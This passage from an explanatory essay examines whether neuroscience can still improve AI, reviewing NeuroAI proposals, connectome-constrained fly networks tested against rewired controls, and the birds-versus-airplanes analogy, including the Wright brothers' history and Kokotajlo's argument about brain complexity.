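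A brain-inspired idea can now get attention if it scores well on a shared test. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which is loosely inspired by the brain, was released in June 2025, and its good score on ARC-AGI-1 drew immediate scrutiny. Within four months of the release, other researchers had shown that the hierarchy contributed little.

The field's small size was therefore probably more a result of poor performance than its original cause. Once deep learning had pulled ahead, the feedback between small size and poor performance made it harder for brain-based alternatives to catch up.

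### The case for bringing the fields back together

In 2023, Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a joint research programme called NeuroAI. They argued that animals are still much better than machines at moving through the world and coping with new situations, and that these abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years before language appeared. They suggested an "embodied Turing test" comparing artificial animals with real ones, for example by testing whether an artificial beaver can build a dam.

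"Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI" addresses the separation between the two fields fairly directly. It calls for training researchers equally in engineering and neuroscience, creating a shared platform for testing virtual animals, and funding basic research on how neurons compute. Its proposed test, in which an artificial beaver has to build a dam, would also give brain modellers and engineers a common measure of success, because a model would have to build something to pass, however well it matched neural recordings.

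*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the report of a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation in August 2025, describes the two fields as "only loosely interconnected". It lists three weaknesses of current AI: it cannot interact with the physical world, it learns in a way that makes it brittle, and it uses too much energy and data. The proposed remedies include designing a robot's body and controller together, and learning at several speeds under the control of chemical signals like those in the brain.

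The complaint that deep learning uses too much energy is weaker than it looks. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) points out that the usual comparison, between a brain that uses tens of watts and a processor that uses hundreds, ignores how much work each does. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces 2.5 words a second, so a 20-watt brain spends about 8 joules per word. An H100 GPU drawing 700 watts uses less energy per word if it generates more than about 88 words a second, which it can do by running a small model for many users at once. This comparison is still rough, since a brain does much more than talk and the largest models need many GPUs. The complaint that deep learning needs too much data is stronger, because children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that language models need.

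*Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that the present system isn't built to understand intelligence at scale and calls for a dedicated research institution. Such an institution would help if the field lacks money and coordination, but much less if it lacks a working method.

### The case that AI no longer needs neuroscience

Sceptics reply that AI has been moving away from the brain for good reasons. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter, makes this case, beginning with the digital computer. John von Neumann's 1945 report on computer design cited only one work, McCulloch and Pitts's paper on networks of idealised neurons. Computer science then developed without much further help from neuroscience, and the essay predicts that AI will do the same.

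Its main evidence is the transformer. Around 2015, recurrent networks, which carry their activity forward from one moment to the next as brains do, seemed the most promising approach to speech and language. Transformers replaced them after 2017, even though they keep no running internal state and read the order of words from labels attached to each one. Their central operation is also hard to imagine in neurons:

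ordinary layer: stored weights × activity
attention: activity × activity

A synapse can plausibly perform the first kind of multiplication, because its strength scales the incoming signal. The essay describes the second kind as, at best, awkward for neurons. Researchers have recently returned to designs that resemble recurrent networks, partly to save energy, but these designs also use operations with no obvious biological counterpart. Digital computers make such operations easy, so engineers have little reason to avoid them.

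The essay is convincing about what AI has needed so far, but its prediction is less secure, because a field can succeed without a source of ideas and still benefit from it later. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain and Meta, takes a middle position in an interview with Singer for *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). According to the article's summary, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and the brain may still be a source of undiscovered ideas for AI in the long term.

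Advocates of reunion could make their case much stronger by pointing to one recent discovery about the brain that improves a large model on a test machine learning researchers already use, and that still helps when other teams remove every other change to the model. The influence Duarte found came largely from much older ideas.

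## Do networks wired like real brains perform better?

The most direct way to test whether neuroscience can still help AI is to copy the wiring of a real brain into an artificial network. Researchers can now do this with connectomes, which are maps of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The first connectome, of a roundworm with 302 neurons, dates from 1986. A map of a fruit fly larva's brain, with about 3,000 neurons, followed in 2023. The brain of an adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons, was mapped in 2024, and an adult male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings, was mapped in 2026. The designers of Spaun and Leabra had no such map and chose the connections between brain areas from much coarser evidence.

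There is good evidence that a connectome helps scientists predict what each neuron in a brain does. The evidence that it helps machines perform tasks better is mixed, and depends heavily on which other networks researchers use for comparison.

### How to build a connectome-constrained network

A connectome-constrained network takes its pattern of connections from a connectome and learns its other parameters by training. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built the best-known example, a model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Each neuron in the model stands for a real one, and two of them connect only if the real neurons share synapses. The voltage V of neuron i follows this equation:

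τᵢ · dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Rᵢ + Iᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · max(0, Vⱼ)
wᵢⱼ = sign × strength per synapse × number of synapses

Here R is the neuron's resting voltage, I is any input from light, and the time constant τ sets how slowly the neuron responds. The connectome gives the number of synapses but doesn't directly show whether each one excites or inhibits, so the team inferred the sign from the transmitter that each cell type releases and the receptors on the receiving cell. Training sets the time constants, the resting voltages and the strength per synapse, but it can't change the number of synapses. For example, if each synapse from one cell type to another has a strength of 0.02, five synapses give a weight of 0.1 and ten give 0.2.

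The fly's eye repeats the same small circuit across its surface, so the team assumed identical wiring at 721 positions and gave all neurons of one type the same properties. This left only 734 parameters to train in a network of 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections. About 130 describe the neuron types, and about 600 describe the strengths of their synapses.

Training has to fill these gaps because a connectome records neither how quickly a neuron responds nor how strongly a synapse acts. The model also leaves out electrical synapses, glia and the chemicals that modulate whole circuits. These missing details can change what a circuit does. Suppose a neuron fires only when signals from two neighbouring points in the eye arrive together, and a moving edge takes 50 milliseconds to get from one point to the other. With the same wiring, the neuron detects edges moving right if the left point's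 signal takes 50 milliseconds longer to reach it, and edges moving left if the right point's signal does.

### Predicting the activity of real neurons

Lappalainen and colleagues trained their network to estimate how each part of a scene was moving, using clips from the animated film *Sintel*. They trained it with backpropagation through time and didn't use recordings from neurons. A small second network converted the model's activity into motion estimates, but it received activity from only one moment at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself.

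The team trained 50 versions of the model and compared their neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had already shown whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or to darkening. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the version that did best on the motion task was right for 30. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors, and predicted that their input cells don't prefer any direction.

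Both the wiring and the training mattered. With the real wiring but random values for the other parameters, the network still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but it predicted the direction a cell prefers poorly. That fits the example above, in which direction depends on timing. Trained networks built using only which types of cell connect, without the neuron-by-neuron detail, predicted activity poorly.

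This success may not carry over to every brain. In a 2025 paper, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar used an artificial "teacher" network in place of a brain. They gave a "student" network the same connections but different neuron properties, then trained it on the teacher's task. The student often learned the task even though its neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's. When they also fitted the student to recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the remaining neurons matched too. Lappalainen and colleagues needed no such recordings, possibly because the fly's neurons are sparsely connected, which they found makes their method more likely to work. They also knew which task the circuit performs, and nobody can describe the task so exactly for most brain areas.

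*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models the fly's central brain without any training, using 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The connection weights come from synapse counts and predicted neurotransmitters, and the neurons' other properties come from earlier measurements. The only free parameter is how much a single synapse changes the voltage of the receiving neuron.

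The team concentrated on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, or mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired. They then activated 106 cell types one at a time in the model, and used light to do the same in living flies:

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
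| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 95% of the cell types, but always predicting "no movement" would have been right for 87%, because so few types have any effect. The model's positive predictions are stronger evidence of its accuracy. Of its 11 positive predictions, 10 were correct, while 11 types picked at random would have included one or two that cause movement. The model also identified a small set of neurons that make up the circuit for grooming the antennae.

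The model's mistakes show what the connectome left out. The model failed to predict that a cell type called Usnea is needed for feeding, and a follow-up experiment suggested that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, which the model does not include. It also missed the role of a cell type called Phantom, which inhibits another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so when Phantom alone was activated, its target had no activity to suppress.

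Shiu and colleagues also shuffled the weights at random, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak ones. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second then made MN9 fire in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas it fired in all of them with the real weights. This shuffle would probably break most pathways, so the result shows that the fly's wiring carries the signal but doesn't show which features of the wiring matter. Still, the model turned an input into the right behaviour without training, which the large simulations with statistically generated synapses could not do. Feeding is close to a reflex, and evolution has already set much of the wiring behind it, so a skill that an animal has to learn would be a harder test.

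Researchers have also begun to predict functions that nobody has yet observed. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, argued from the fly's wiring that six cell types help it recognise shapes by responding to the orientation of edges. Experiments can test this prediction.

### Comparing fly-based networks with ordinary ones

Better predictions help neuroscientists, but AI designers want networks that perform better. The most widely quoted results compare a network based on the fly brain with a conventional network of a quite different design.

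*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) presents the ConnectomeX project and its image network, FlyVision. On MNIST, FlyVision reached 99.34% accuracy with 80,608 parameters, while ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, reached 99.22% with 11.2 million. FlyVision did worse on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, scoring 78.03% to ResNet-18's 83.44%. On ImageNet, its best version reached 66.53% with 3.7 million parameters, compared with 69.25% for ResNet-18 with 11.7 million.

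FlyVision had fewer parameters but needed more computation, because its recurrent stages apply the same weights more than once. A closely related version needed 14.8 billion operations per ImageNet picture, about four times as many as ResNet-18. On chest X-rays, a smaller FlyVision that ran its recurrent stages fewer times scored 92.60%, slightly better than ResNet-18's 91.56%, with about a third of the operations.

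ResNet-18 is also easy to beat on size, because its designers were not trying to make it small. MobileNetV2, which Google researchers designed for phones in 2018, reached 72.0% on ImageNet with 3.4 million parameters and about 0.6 billion operations. It is smaller and more accurate than the best FlyVision model, and it takes far less computation to run.

FlyVision's convolutional layers are arranged according to a few principles from the fly, such as separate pathways for light and dark, but they don't copy the fly's wiring either. Li and colleagues leave it to later work to remove these features one at a time, so nobody knows which of them contribute to the network's accuracy.

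At a 2025 conference on artificial general intelligence, Shiyu Yu, Joshua Vogelstein and colleagues presented a "biological processing unit" built from the connectome of a fruit fly larva, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They left the connectome's weights unchanged and trained only the layers that fed data into it and read the answer out. The system reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10, better than ordinary fully connected networks of similar size.

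The same project is the likely source of press claims that a fly network is ten times more efficient than a transformer. Yu's team also trained a version of the network on 10,000 games to choose chess moves. It reached 60% accuracy, which the team described as nearly ten times better than a transformer of any size. That figure compares accuracy after a small amount of training, not energy use or speed. Google DeepMind built the benchmark from 10 million games, and its own 270-million-parameter transformer reached grandmaster level at fast chess after training on data from all of them. Transformers have little built-in knowledge of a chessboard, so they are likely to do badly when trained on a thousandth of the games.

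The fly-based player also used a graph neural network, a design suited to relations between pieces and squares, to process the board before the larva's wiring did. A version with convolutional layers and about 2 million parameters also beat a transformer of equal size, but convolution has built-in assumptions about grids. To test whether the larva's wiring helped, researchers would have to keep these layers and shuffle only the wiring between them.

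A mouse model raises a similar problem. In 2022, Guozhang Chen, Franz Scherr and Wolfgang Maass used surrogate gradients to train a detailed model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, with about 52,000 spiking neurons. It learned five visual tasks, including recognising digits and detecting when a picture differed from the one before, and it handled noise absent from its training better than convolutional networks did. This was an important advance on the untrained simulations because it showed that a biologically detailed network can learn useful tasks when its weights are trained. But the model's wiring came from measured probabilities of connection between cell types, not from a neuron-by-neuron map. The model also differs from a convolutional network in its neurons and signals as well as its wiring, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the wiring.

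### Testing the wiring with rewired controls

A rewired control avoids that problem. It is a network with the same size and connection counts as the connectome but with shuffled wiring. The usual method picks two connections at random and swaps their targets:

before: A → B and C → D
after: A → D and C → B

The swaps leave every neuron with as many inputs and outputs as before, so highly connected neurons, or hubs, remain hubs. After enough swaps, little else of the original wiring remains. A weaker control keeps only the total number of connections and places them at random, which also destroys the hubs. If the fly's wiring beats only the weaker control, its advantage may come from having hubs, which an engineer could add without a connectome.

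Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, showed that the apparent advantage of a fly's wiring depended on the control. He trained the fly vision model from Lappalainen's team to report which way an edge was moving. At first the real wiring looked much better than a random network, with an error of 0.514 after five training steps compared with 0.698. But both networks had started from parameters already trained on the real wiring. When Dhiman started both from the same untrained values, the difference in error disappeared. The real wiring still produced slightly less neural activity, which could have meant lower energy use, but that advantage also disappeared when he used a control that preserved each neuron's connection counts. The average error across five rewired networks was 0.517, compared with 0.516 for the real wiring.

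Dhiman's experiment is good evidence that a poor control can create a false advantage, but weak evidence that wiring doesn't matter. He made 250,000 swaps in a network of 1.5 million connections, so at least two-thirds of each "rewired" network still matched the fly's. He also trained the networks for only five or ten steps. Their task was to output the two coordinates of points on a circle, and always answering zero gives an average squared error of 0.5. If Dhiman's software averaged the error over the two coordinates, as is usual, neither network had learned anything yet.

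### Controlling a simulated fly

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained networks for much longer on a task close to what the wiring evolved for. Its controller, FlyGM, uses the adult female connectome to move a simulated fly's body. Each neuron's state is 32 numbers. At every step, the neuron adds up the states of the neurons that connect to it, weighted by synapse counts, and a small network shared by all neurons calculates its new state. Training adjusts this shared network, a set of properties for each neuron, and the input and output layers, but not the synaptic weights.

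FlyGM first learned to imitate an ordinary network that could already control walking and flight, and then improved through reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues trained three other networks the same way. The table gives the average error, in degrees, in the direction the fly faced while walking.

| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Moderate turn, 3 cm/s | Sharp turn, 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
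| Fly's wiring | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Rewired, same connection counts | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random connections | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary fully connected network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The fly's wiring had the lowest error every time. The rewired network was worse than the ordinary one in three of the four conditions, so sparse connections with the right counts alone gave no advantage here. Much of the random network's failure on sharp turns probably comes from the loss of hubs, since the rewired network kept them and did far better on those turns.

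Jin and colleagues report that FlyGM still beat all the control networks when they removed its synapse counts and signs, which suggests that the pattern of connections was responsible. Without this test, the counts and signs could have explained FlyGM's advantage, because the controls' connections all had equal strength. Some of the signs may have been wrong in any case, because the team counted glutamate as excitatory. It usually is in mammals, but it often inhibits neurons in a fly's brain.

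It is less clear why the pattern helps. FlyGM compresses all the readings from the body into a short summary and sends the same summary to every sensory neuron, so the sensors on a leg have no special link to the neurons that would normally serve that leg. The advantage can't, then, depend on the fly's exact match between body parts and sensory neurons. FlyGM also took longer to compute each step and used more memory than an ordinary network, which would matter in a robot.

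### Addition and language on a fly's wiring

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, used the male fly's connectome to test whether its wiring helps with tasks that no fly has faced, such as addition. Their network has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, which represent 124 million synapses. They trained one weight for every connection and used the connectome only to determine which connections exist, ignoring synapse counts and signs.

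The addition task used pairs of numbers that summed to at most 100. After training on 3,584 sums, the network with the real wiring got 92.77% of unseen sums right on average, compared with 67.93% for rewired controls. Its four training runs varied a lot, and the worst reached 78.79%.

In the language task, the network received signals through neurons that normally carry sensations from the fly's legs, then answered questions using a vocabulary of 100 words. For example, it might receive signals for strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement on another, and had to describe the events in the right order. Cho and colleagues tested it on pairs of scenes that differed only in the order of events, each with its own correct sentence. The network passed only if it gave both correct pairings of scene and sentence a higher probability than both incorrect ones, which would happen by chance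 one time in six. The real wiring passed 61.59% of these tests and the rewired controls 44.17%, averaged over four ways of attaching the words to the network. With one of those arrangements, the team tried 20 different rewired controls, and the best scored 58.85%, compared with 71.35% for the fly's wiring.

These controls were much more thorough than Dhiman's. Cho and colleagues made five swaps per connection, which left only about 0.6% of the original connections in place, and trained the networks long enough to learn the tasks. On this evidence, the fly's arrangement of connections also helps with tasks other than fly behaviour.

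However, much of the benefit came from having a large, sparse network of any kind. The team also tested a dense network with about the same number of weights but only 5,058 units, all connected to one another. It passed 8.72% of the language tests. A rewired sparse network scored about 35 percentage points higher, and the fly's wiring added another 17, so about two-thirds of the gain did not depend on the fly's particular arrangement. This split is rough, because the sparse networks also had 33 times as many units to hold information.

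Two-way connections may explain the remaining third. In the fly, about 30% of connections have a partner that runs in the opposite direction. Swapping reduces this share to about 0.5%. These pairs form small loops that could help a network remember its recent input. If a random network with 30% two-way connections did as well as the fly's, an engineer would need only that statistic, not the connectome. Cho and colleagues suggest controls that preserve two-way connections and other such features, but did not run them.

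### When random wiring does better

In a third whole-brain study, some random networks performed better than the fly's wiring. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) connected a model of the fly's eye to the female connectome and trained the combined network to judge simple pictures. Training could weaken a connection or reverse its sign, but couldn't strengthen it beyond the limit set by its synapse count. After activity had moved through the network for three steps, a simple classifier read the answer from the Kenyon cells, a group of neurons involved in learning and decisions.

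Even before training, the network told blue from yellow 92% of the time. Training raised this to almost 100%, but every shuffled network did equally well. Telling circles from stars was harder, especially because the training shapes appeared in one half of the visual field and the test shapes in the other. The network with the fly's wiring reached 64%, where guessing would give 50%. It could also judge which of two colours had more dots, with 64% accuracy when one colour had 1.5 times as many dots and 85% when it had five times as many.

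The researchers compared the real wiring with four controls that differed in how they treated connection length. They calculated total wiring cost by multiplying the distance between each connected pair of neurons by the number of synapses they share, then adding the results. Ten synapses across 20 micrometres therefore count the same as two across 100.

| Control | What it keeps from the fly | Accuracy on shapes and dots |
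|---|---|---|
| Random targets | Number of outgoing connections per neuron | Higher than the fly's |
| Random targets, then pruned | Total wiring cost | Higher than the fly's |
| Synapses shuffled among pairs at similar distances | Total wiring cost and the mix of short and long connections | Slightly lower than the fly's |
| Synapse counts shuffled within each neuron's connections | Which neurons connect | Slightly lower than the fly's |

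Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's network is the most accurate at a given wiring cost, but their pruned network had the same total cost and was more accurate. The results support a narrower claim, that the fly's network is the most accurate among networks with the same mix of short and long connections. However, they tested only one random network of each type, and the differences were small.

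Random wiring probably performed better because long connections spread activity quickly. In the random networks, signals reached almost every neuron by the second step, so much more of the network could contribute to the answer within the three steps allowed. Cho and colleagues gave their network 64 steps for each sum, which left plenty of time for signals to travel through the fly's longer routes. This could explain why the two studies disagree about whether the fly's wiring is better than random wiring, though they also differ in their tasks and in how freely training could change the weights.

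A fly has to grow its connections, fit them into a tiny head and supply them with energy. On a GPU, simulating a connection between neurons that are far apart in the fly takes almost no extra time or energy. Some features of a connectome may therefore solve problems that don't arise in software, and copying them could make an AI system worse. Neuromorphic chips are a partial exception, since messages between distant processors take time and energy.

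### Where anatomical detail has helped

Anatomical detail has been most useful for predicting the activity of real neurons. Lappalainen's team and Shiu's both made predictions that they could check against living flies, and those predictions became much worse when they removed or shuffled the detailed wiring. This is strong evidence that biological detail can matter, but much weaker evidence that it improves AI, because a network can match a fly's neurons perfectly and still do only what a fly does.

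The best evidence that real wiring improves task performance comes from the simulated fly body and the male connectome. In both cases, the useful detail was which neurons connect. FlyGM kept its advantage without synapse counts or signs, and the addition and language networks never used them. Shiu and colleagues needed the real weights because they did no training, whereas a trained network can find suitable weights or compensate for crude ones. An AI designer who borrows from a connectome can therefore probably ignore much of its biological detail.

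Generic sparsity explains much of the rest. The dense network's poor result on the language task is one piece of evidence. Cho and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by McAllister and colleagues, in which small pieces of the fly connectome did about as well as random networks on the tasks, although they coped better with the loss of neurons and did more with a given total connection strength.

None of these experiments shows that a connectome makes a system broadly capable. The networks with the clearest advantage over rewired controls learned to walk, add small numbers or describe a few sensations, and all of them learned by backpropagation. They also had little training data by current standards. With more data, the fly network's advantage might shrink, as convolution's did. Researchers could test this by training the real and rewired networks on more and more data.

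A fly may also be the wrong animal to copy. People who hope to learn about general intelligence from brains mostly care about the mammalian cortex, and nobody has a complete connectome of even a mouse's brain. A map published in 2025 covers about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly 500 million synapses, four times as many as in the male fly's whole nervous system. But most of the long connections in it extend beyond the mapped volume.

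## The argument from birds and airplanes

Many AI researchers never expected copying the brain to help, and they often cite the history of flight as their reason. Inventors who built flapping wings failed, while airplanes succeeded with fixed wings. If the analogy holds, brain-based systems may have fallen behind because their designers copied features of the brain that intelligence doesn't require.

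### The argument and its targets

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People learned to fly by finding the principles of aerodynamics, not by copying feathers and flapping.
2. Intelligence resembles flight in the relevant way, because it rests on general principles that brains use and machines could use differently.
3. So building an intelligent machine does not require copying the brain.

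Maurice Wilkes, who built one of the first modern computers, made an early version of this argument in 1968. He wrote that engineers who drew inspiration from animals "have usually been misled", and gave flapping-wing machines as his example (quoted on AZ Quotes). Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig note in their standard AI textbook that aeronautical engineers do not aim to build "machines that fly so exactly like pigeons that they can fool even other pigeons".

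The fullest version of the argument comes from Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), which they followed with a 1998 magazine article, "On Computational Wings". They attacked the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They wrote that making a program hide its inhuman talents is like gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane.

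Hayes and Ford were therefore mainly objecting to the imitation of human behaviour. A machine could pass or fail the Turing test whether or not it was built like a brain. Using their argument against brain-based architectures extends it from copying what people do to copying how brains work. Their history of flight does cover this second kind of copying, since early gliders imitated the structure of birds. They even defend it as a starting point, arguing that when nobody knew how birds stayed up, it made sense to copy as much as possible, "if only to find out what aspects were essential".

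### What the Wright brothers took from birds

The argument's historical premise is only partly true. Otto Lilienthal, the German engineer whose gliders inspired the Wright brothers, took the shapes of his test wings from birds. *The Stepping Stones of Flight* (2020) describes how he studied stork wings, built replicas and measured their lift, in experiments that took nearly twenty years. His work counts against Hayes and Ford's claim that nobody discovered the airfoil (the wing shape that produces lift) in nature because real wings are too complicated to suggest it.

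Orville Wright recalls in *How We Made the First Flight* that in 1899 a book on ornithology aroused the brothers' interest in flight. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), a letter to a leading authority on gliders, describes what Wilbur had learned from buzzards. Lilienthal had kept his balance by shifting his weight, but Wilbur thought birds had a more powerful method. A buzzard tipped over by a gust seemed to twist one wing tip up and the other down, which rolled it level again. Wilbur planned to use the same principle in his glider, and suggested that Chanute twist a square cardboard tube to see how it would work. The brothers' system, called wing warping, twisted the wings to increase lift on one side.

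It is less certain that birds gave the Wright brothers the idea. Smithsonian Magazine (2020) writes that the brothers confirmed it by watching vultures, and quotes Orville's remark that learning flight from a bird was like learning magic from a magician, because you notice much more once you know the trick. Wilbur's letter is stronger evidence that birds influenced the design, since he wrote it while still planning the machine, but it does not show whether the idea or the observation of birds came first.

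Watching birds also helped the brothers judge other people's ideas. Many experimenters built gliders with wings in a shallow V, which was supposed to keep the glider level automatically. In *Observations on Soaring*, Wilbur Wright (1900) noted that buzzards, which hold their wings this way, had more trouble in strong winds than hawks and eagles, which hold theirs level. He concluded that the V shape helped only in still air.

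Observation could not tell the brothers how large a wing to build. For that they used a formula:

L = k · S · V² · C

L is the lift in pounds, S is the wing's area in square feet, V is the speed of the air in miles per hour, and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. The constant k converts these into a force. Engineers had long used 0.005 for k, but the Wrights' measurements put it at about 0.0033. For a wing of 300 square feet with C = 0.5 in a wind of 20 miles per hour, the difference is large:

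0.005 × 300 × 20² × 0.5 = 300 pounds
0.0033 × 300 × 20² × 0.5 = 198 pounds

The brothers' 1901 glider lifted much less than they had calculated, so they built a wind tunnel and tested roughly 200 small wings. The tests showed that Lilienthal's table was fairly accurate for the wing shape he had used. The wrong value of k had caused much of the shortfall, though *The Stepping Stones of Flight* attributes the brothers' early trouble to errors in Lilienthal's results. The tests also showed that long, narrow wings worked better than short, broad ones. In a letter held by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, Orville credited "laboratory work" with making their first powered machine possible.

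Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* argues that too much attention to birds often held back aircraft design. Birds still helped the Wrights, because twisting a wing turned out to be useful even though flapping did not. The brothers could tell the difference because they tested each idea separately. The history therefore supports taking principles from nature and testing them, rather than ignoring nature. *Biological Blueprints for Next Generation AI Systems* (Dean, Fan and colleagues, 2019) similarly says that engineers usually find it more practical to translate nature's ideas into current technology than to reproduce its solutions in detail.

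Researchers have often not tested brain-based AI in this way. Spaun's builders, for example, showed that their whole system worked, but nobody has shown which of its brain-like features it needed. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is an exception, because other teams soon tested its hierarchy separately.

### Does intelligence have an aerodynamics?

The comparison with flight also assumes that intelligence has general principles like those of aerodynamics. Hayes and Ford think computer science supplies them. Ford (2019) wrote that "laws of thought" apply to both people and machines, just as the laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing. But the theory of computation mostly describes which problems a machine can solve and how many steps the solutions take. It doesn't predict which program will learn to hold a conversation. Researchers also have no agreed measure of intelligence that they could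 use the way engineers use lift.

This difference is smaller than it looks, because the Wrights flew before anyone had a full theory of wings. They needed reliable measurements more than a theory, and deep learning has some reliable measurements. A language model's error in predicting the next word falls fairly smoothly as its size, data and computing power increase, so researchers can use small models to estimate how well a large one will predict text, which is a little like testing a small wing in a wind tunnel. But an airplane needs a definite amount of lift to leave the ground, and researchers know of no level of prediction error at which a model can do a scientist's job.

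Brain modellers use a different kind of measurement, such as how well a network predicts the activity of real neurons. This is like judging an airplane by how closely it resembles a stork rather than by how much lift it produces.

Flight may also be easier to achieve than intelligence. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, which suggests that many designs can work, while human-level intelligence evolved only once. This is a reason to be careful with the analogy, but it is not strong evidence that only a brain-like design can work. Such intelligence may be rare because large brains take a lot of energy to grow and maintain. Today's language models are better evidence on this question than birds or airplanes, because they already do many kinds of intellectual work without closely copying the brain.

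Aircraft still cannot do everything birds can. UC Davis' *Geometric Analysis Reveals How Birds Mastered Flight* describes how hawks land by nearly stopping in mid-air, which no aircraft can match. Language models similarly need far more text than a child hears. How much these weaknesses matter depends on the job. An airline has runways, so its planes don't need to perch, but someone designing a drone that lands on branches would have good reason to study hawks.

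When Harvard created an institute for research on natural and artificial intelligence, Samuel Gershman, a neuroscientist there, suggested limiting its computers to the power of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs. The directors did not take his advice, he writes in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). The limit would have given researchers a much stronger reason to copy the brain.

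### Kokotajlo's argument about complexity

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* used the analogy for a different purpose, to answer people who thought powerful AI must be far away because the brain is so complicated, mysterious and efficient. He argued that evolution tends to produce complicated and efficient organs even when a simple, wasteful machine could do the same job.

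Even if a simple network ten times the size of a human brain were enough for powerful AI, natural selection would have worked against that design. A brain that large would need about ten times the energy and would make birth much harder. A longer childhood would provide more experience to learn from but also more chances to die. Evolution would therefore favour instincts and specialised circuits, and the human brain would look as complicated as it does now.

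The argument is really about probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a large, simple network would be enough. If it would not be enough, the brain is certain to be complicated. If it would, the brain is still 95% likely to be complicated, for the reasons above. The chance that a simple network is enough, given that the brain is complicated, is then:

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.49

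With these made-up numbers, learning that the brain is complicated lowers the chance only from 50% to 49%. Kokotajlo says critics should instead name a specific property of the brain and argue both that powerful AI needs it and that engineers won't find a way to build it soon after they have enough computing power.

Kokotajlo's bolder claim is that powerful AI might arrive soon after computers can train a network as large as a human brain for the equivalent of a human lifetime. He bases this on engine data collected by an assistant, which showed that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight, as he had expected before he saw the data. He infers that the decade of the first flight depended on progress in engines, and that insight and experiment determined who made it. He calls this weak evidence and says the engine data are incomplete.

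In a 1901 lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright said that engineers could already build engines light and powerful enough to fly, and that balance and steering were the main obstacles. Samuel Langley's 1903 airplane crashed into the Potomac River twice, even though its engine had several times as much power per pound as the Wrights' engine. This partly supports Wright by showing that power was not enough, but Kokotajlo's claim still holds because the Wrights solved the problem of control within a few years.

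One of Kokotajlo's own examples had the same problem. To show that stronger engines reduce the need for insight, he imagined a U-shaped craft with helicopter rotors at its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it stable. A reader replied that a low centre of gravity would not stabilise it, and Kokotajlo admitted the mistake. The Wrights had warned against a similar idea in *The Early History of the Airplane*, which describes experimenters who hung the weight far below the wings and found that the machine swung like a pendulum.

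Another reader asked whether different examples would support the opposite conclusion. Stars prove that nuclear fusion can release energy, and physicists have known for decades that temperature and pressure are central to it, but nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant. Flight may be an unusually encouraging case. Kokotajlo himself wanted a study of other attempts to build something that already existed in nature.

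His argument weakens one reason for building brain-like AI, the belief that anything as capable as a brain must be as complicated as one. The argument gives no reason to think a brain-like design would fail.

### What deep learning borrowed from the brain

*Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* turns the analogy around by asking whether an airplane is more like a bird or a blimp. It answers that an airplane is more like a bird, because both have wings, and argues that AI is similarly more like a brain than like an ordinary algorithm. Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the brain can inspire new algorithms and can also show that an existing algorithm is on the right track, if something similar turns up in the brain. The two are easy to confuse, because a likeness that researchers noticed later can look like the origin of an idea. Four well-known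 examples have quite different histories.

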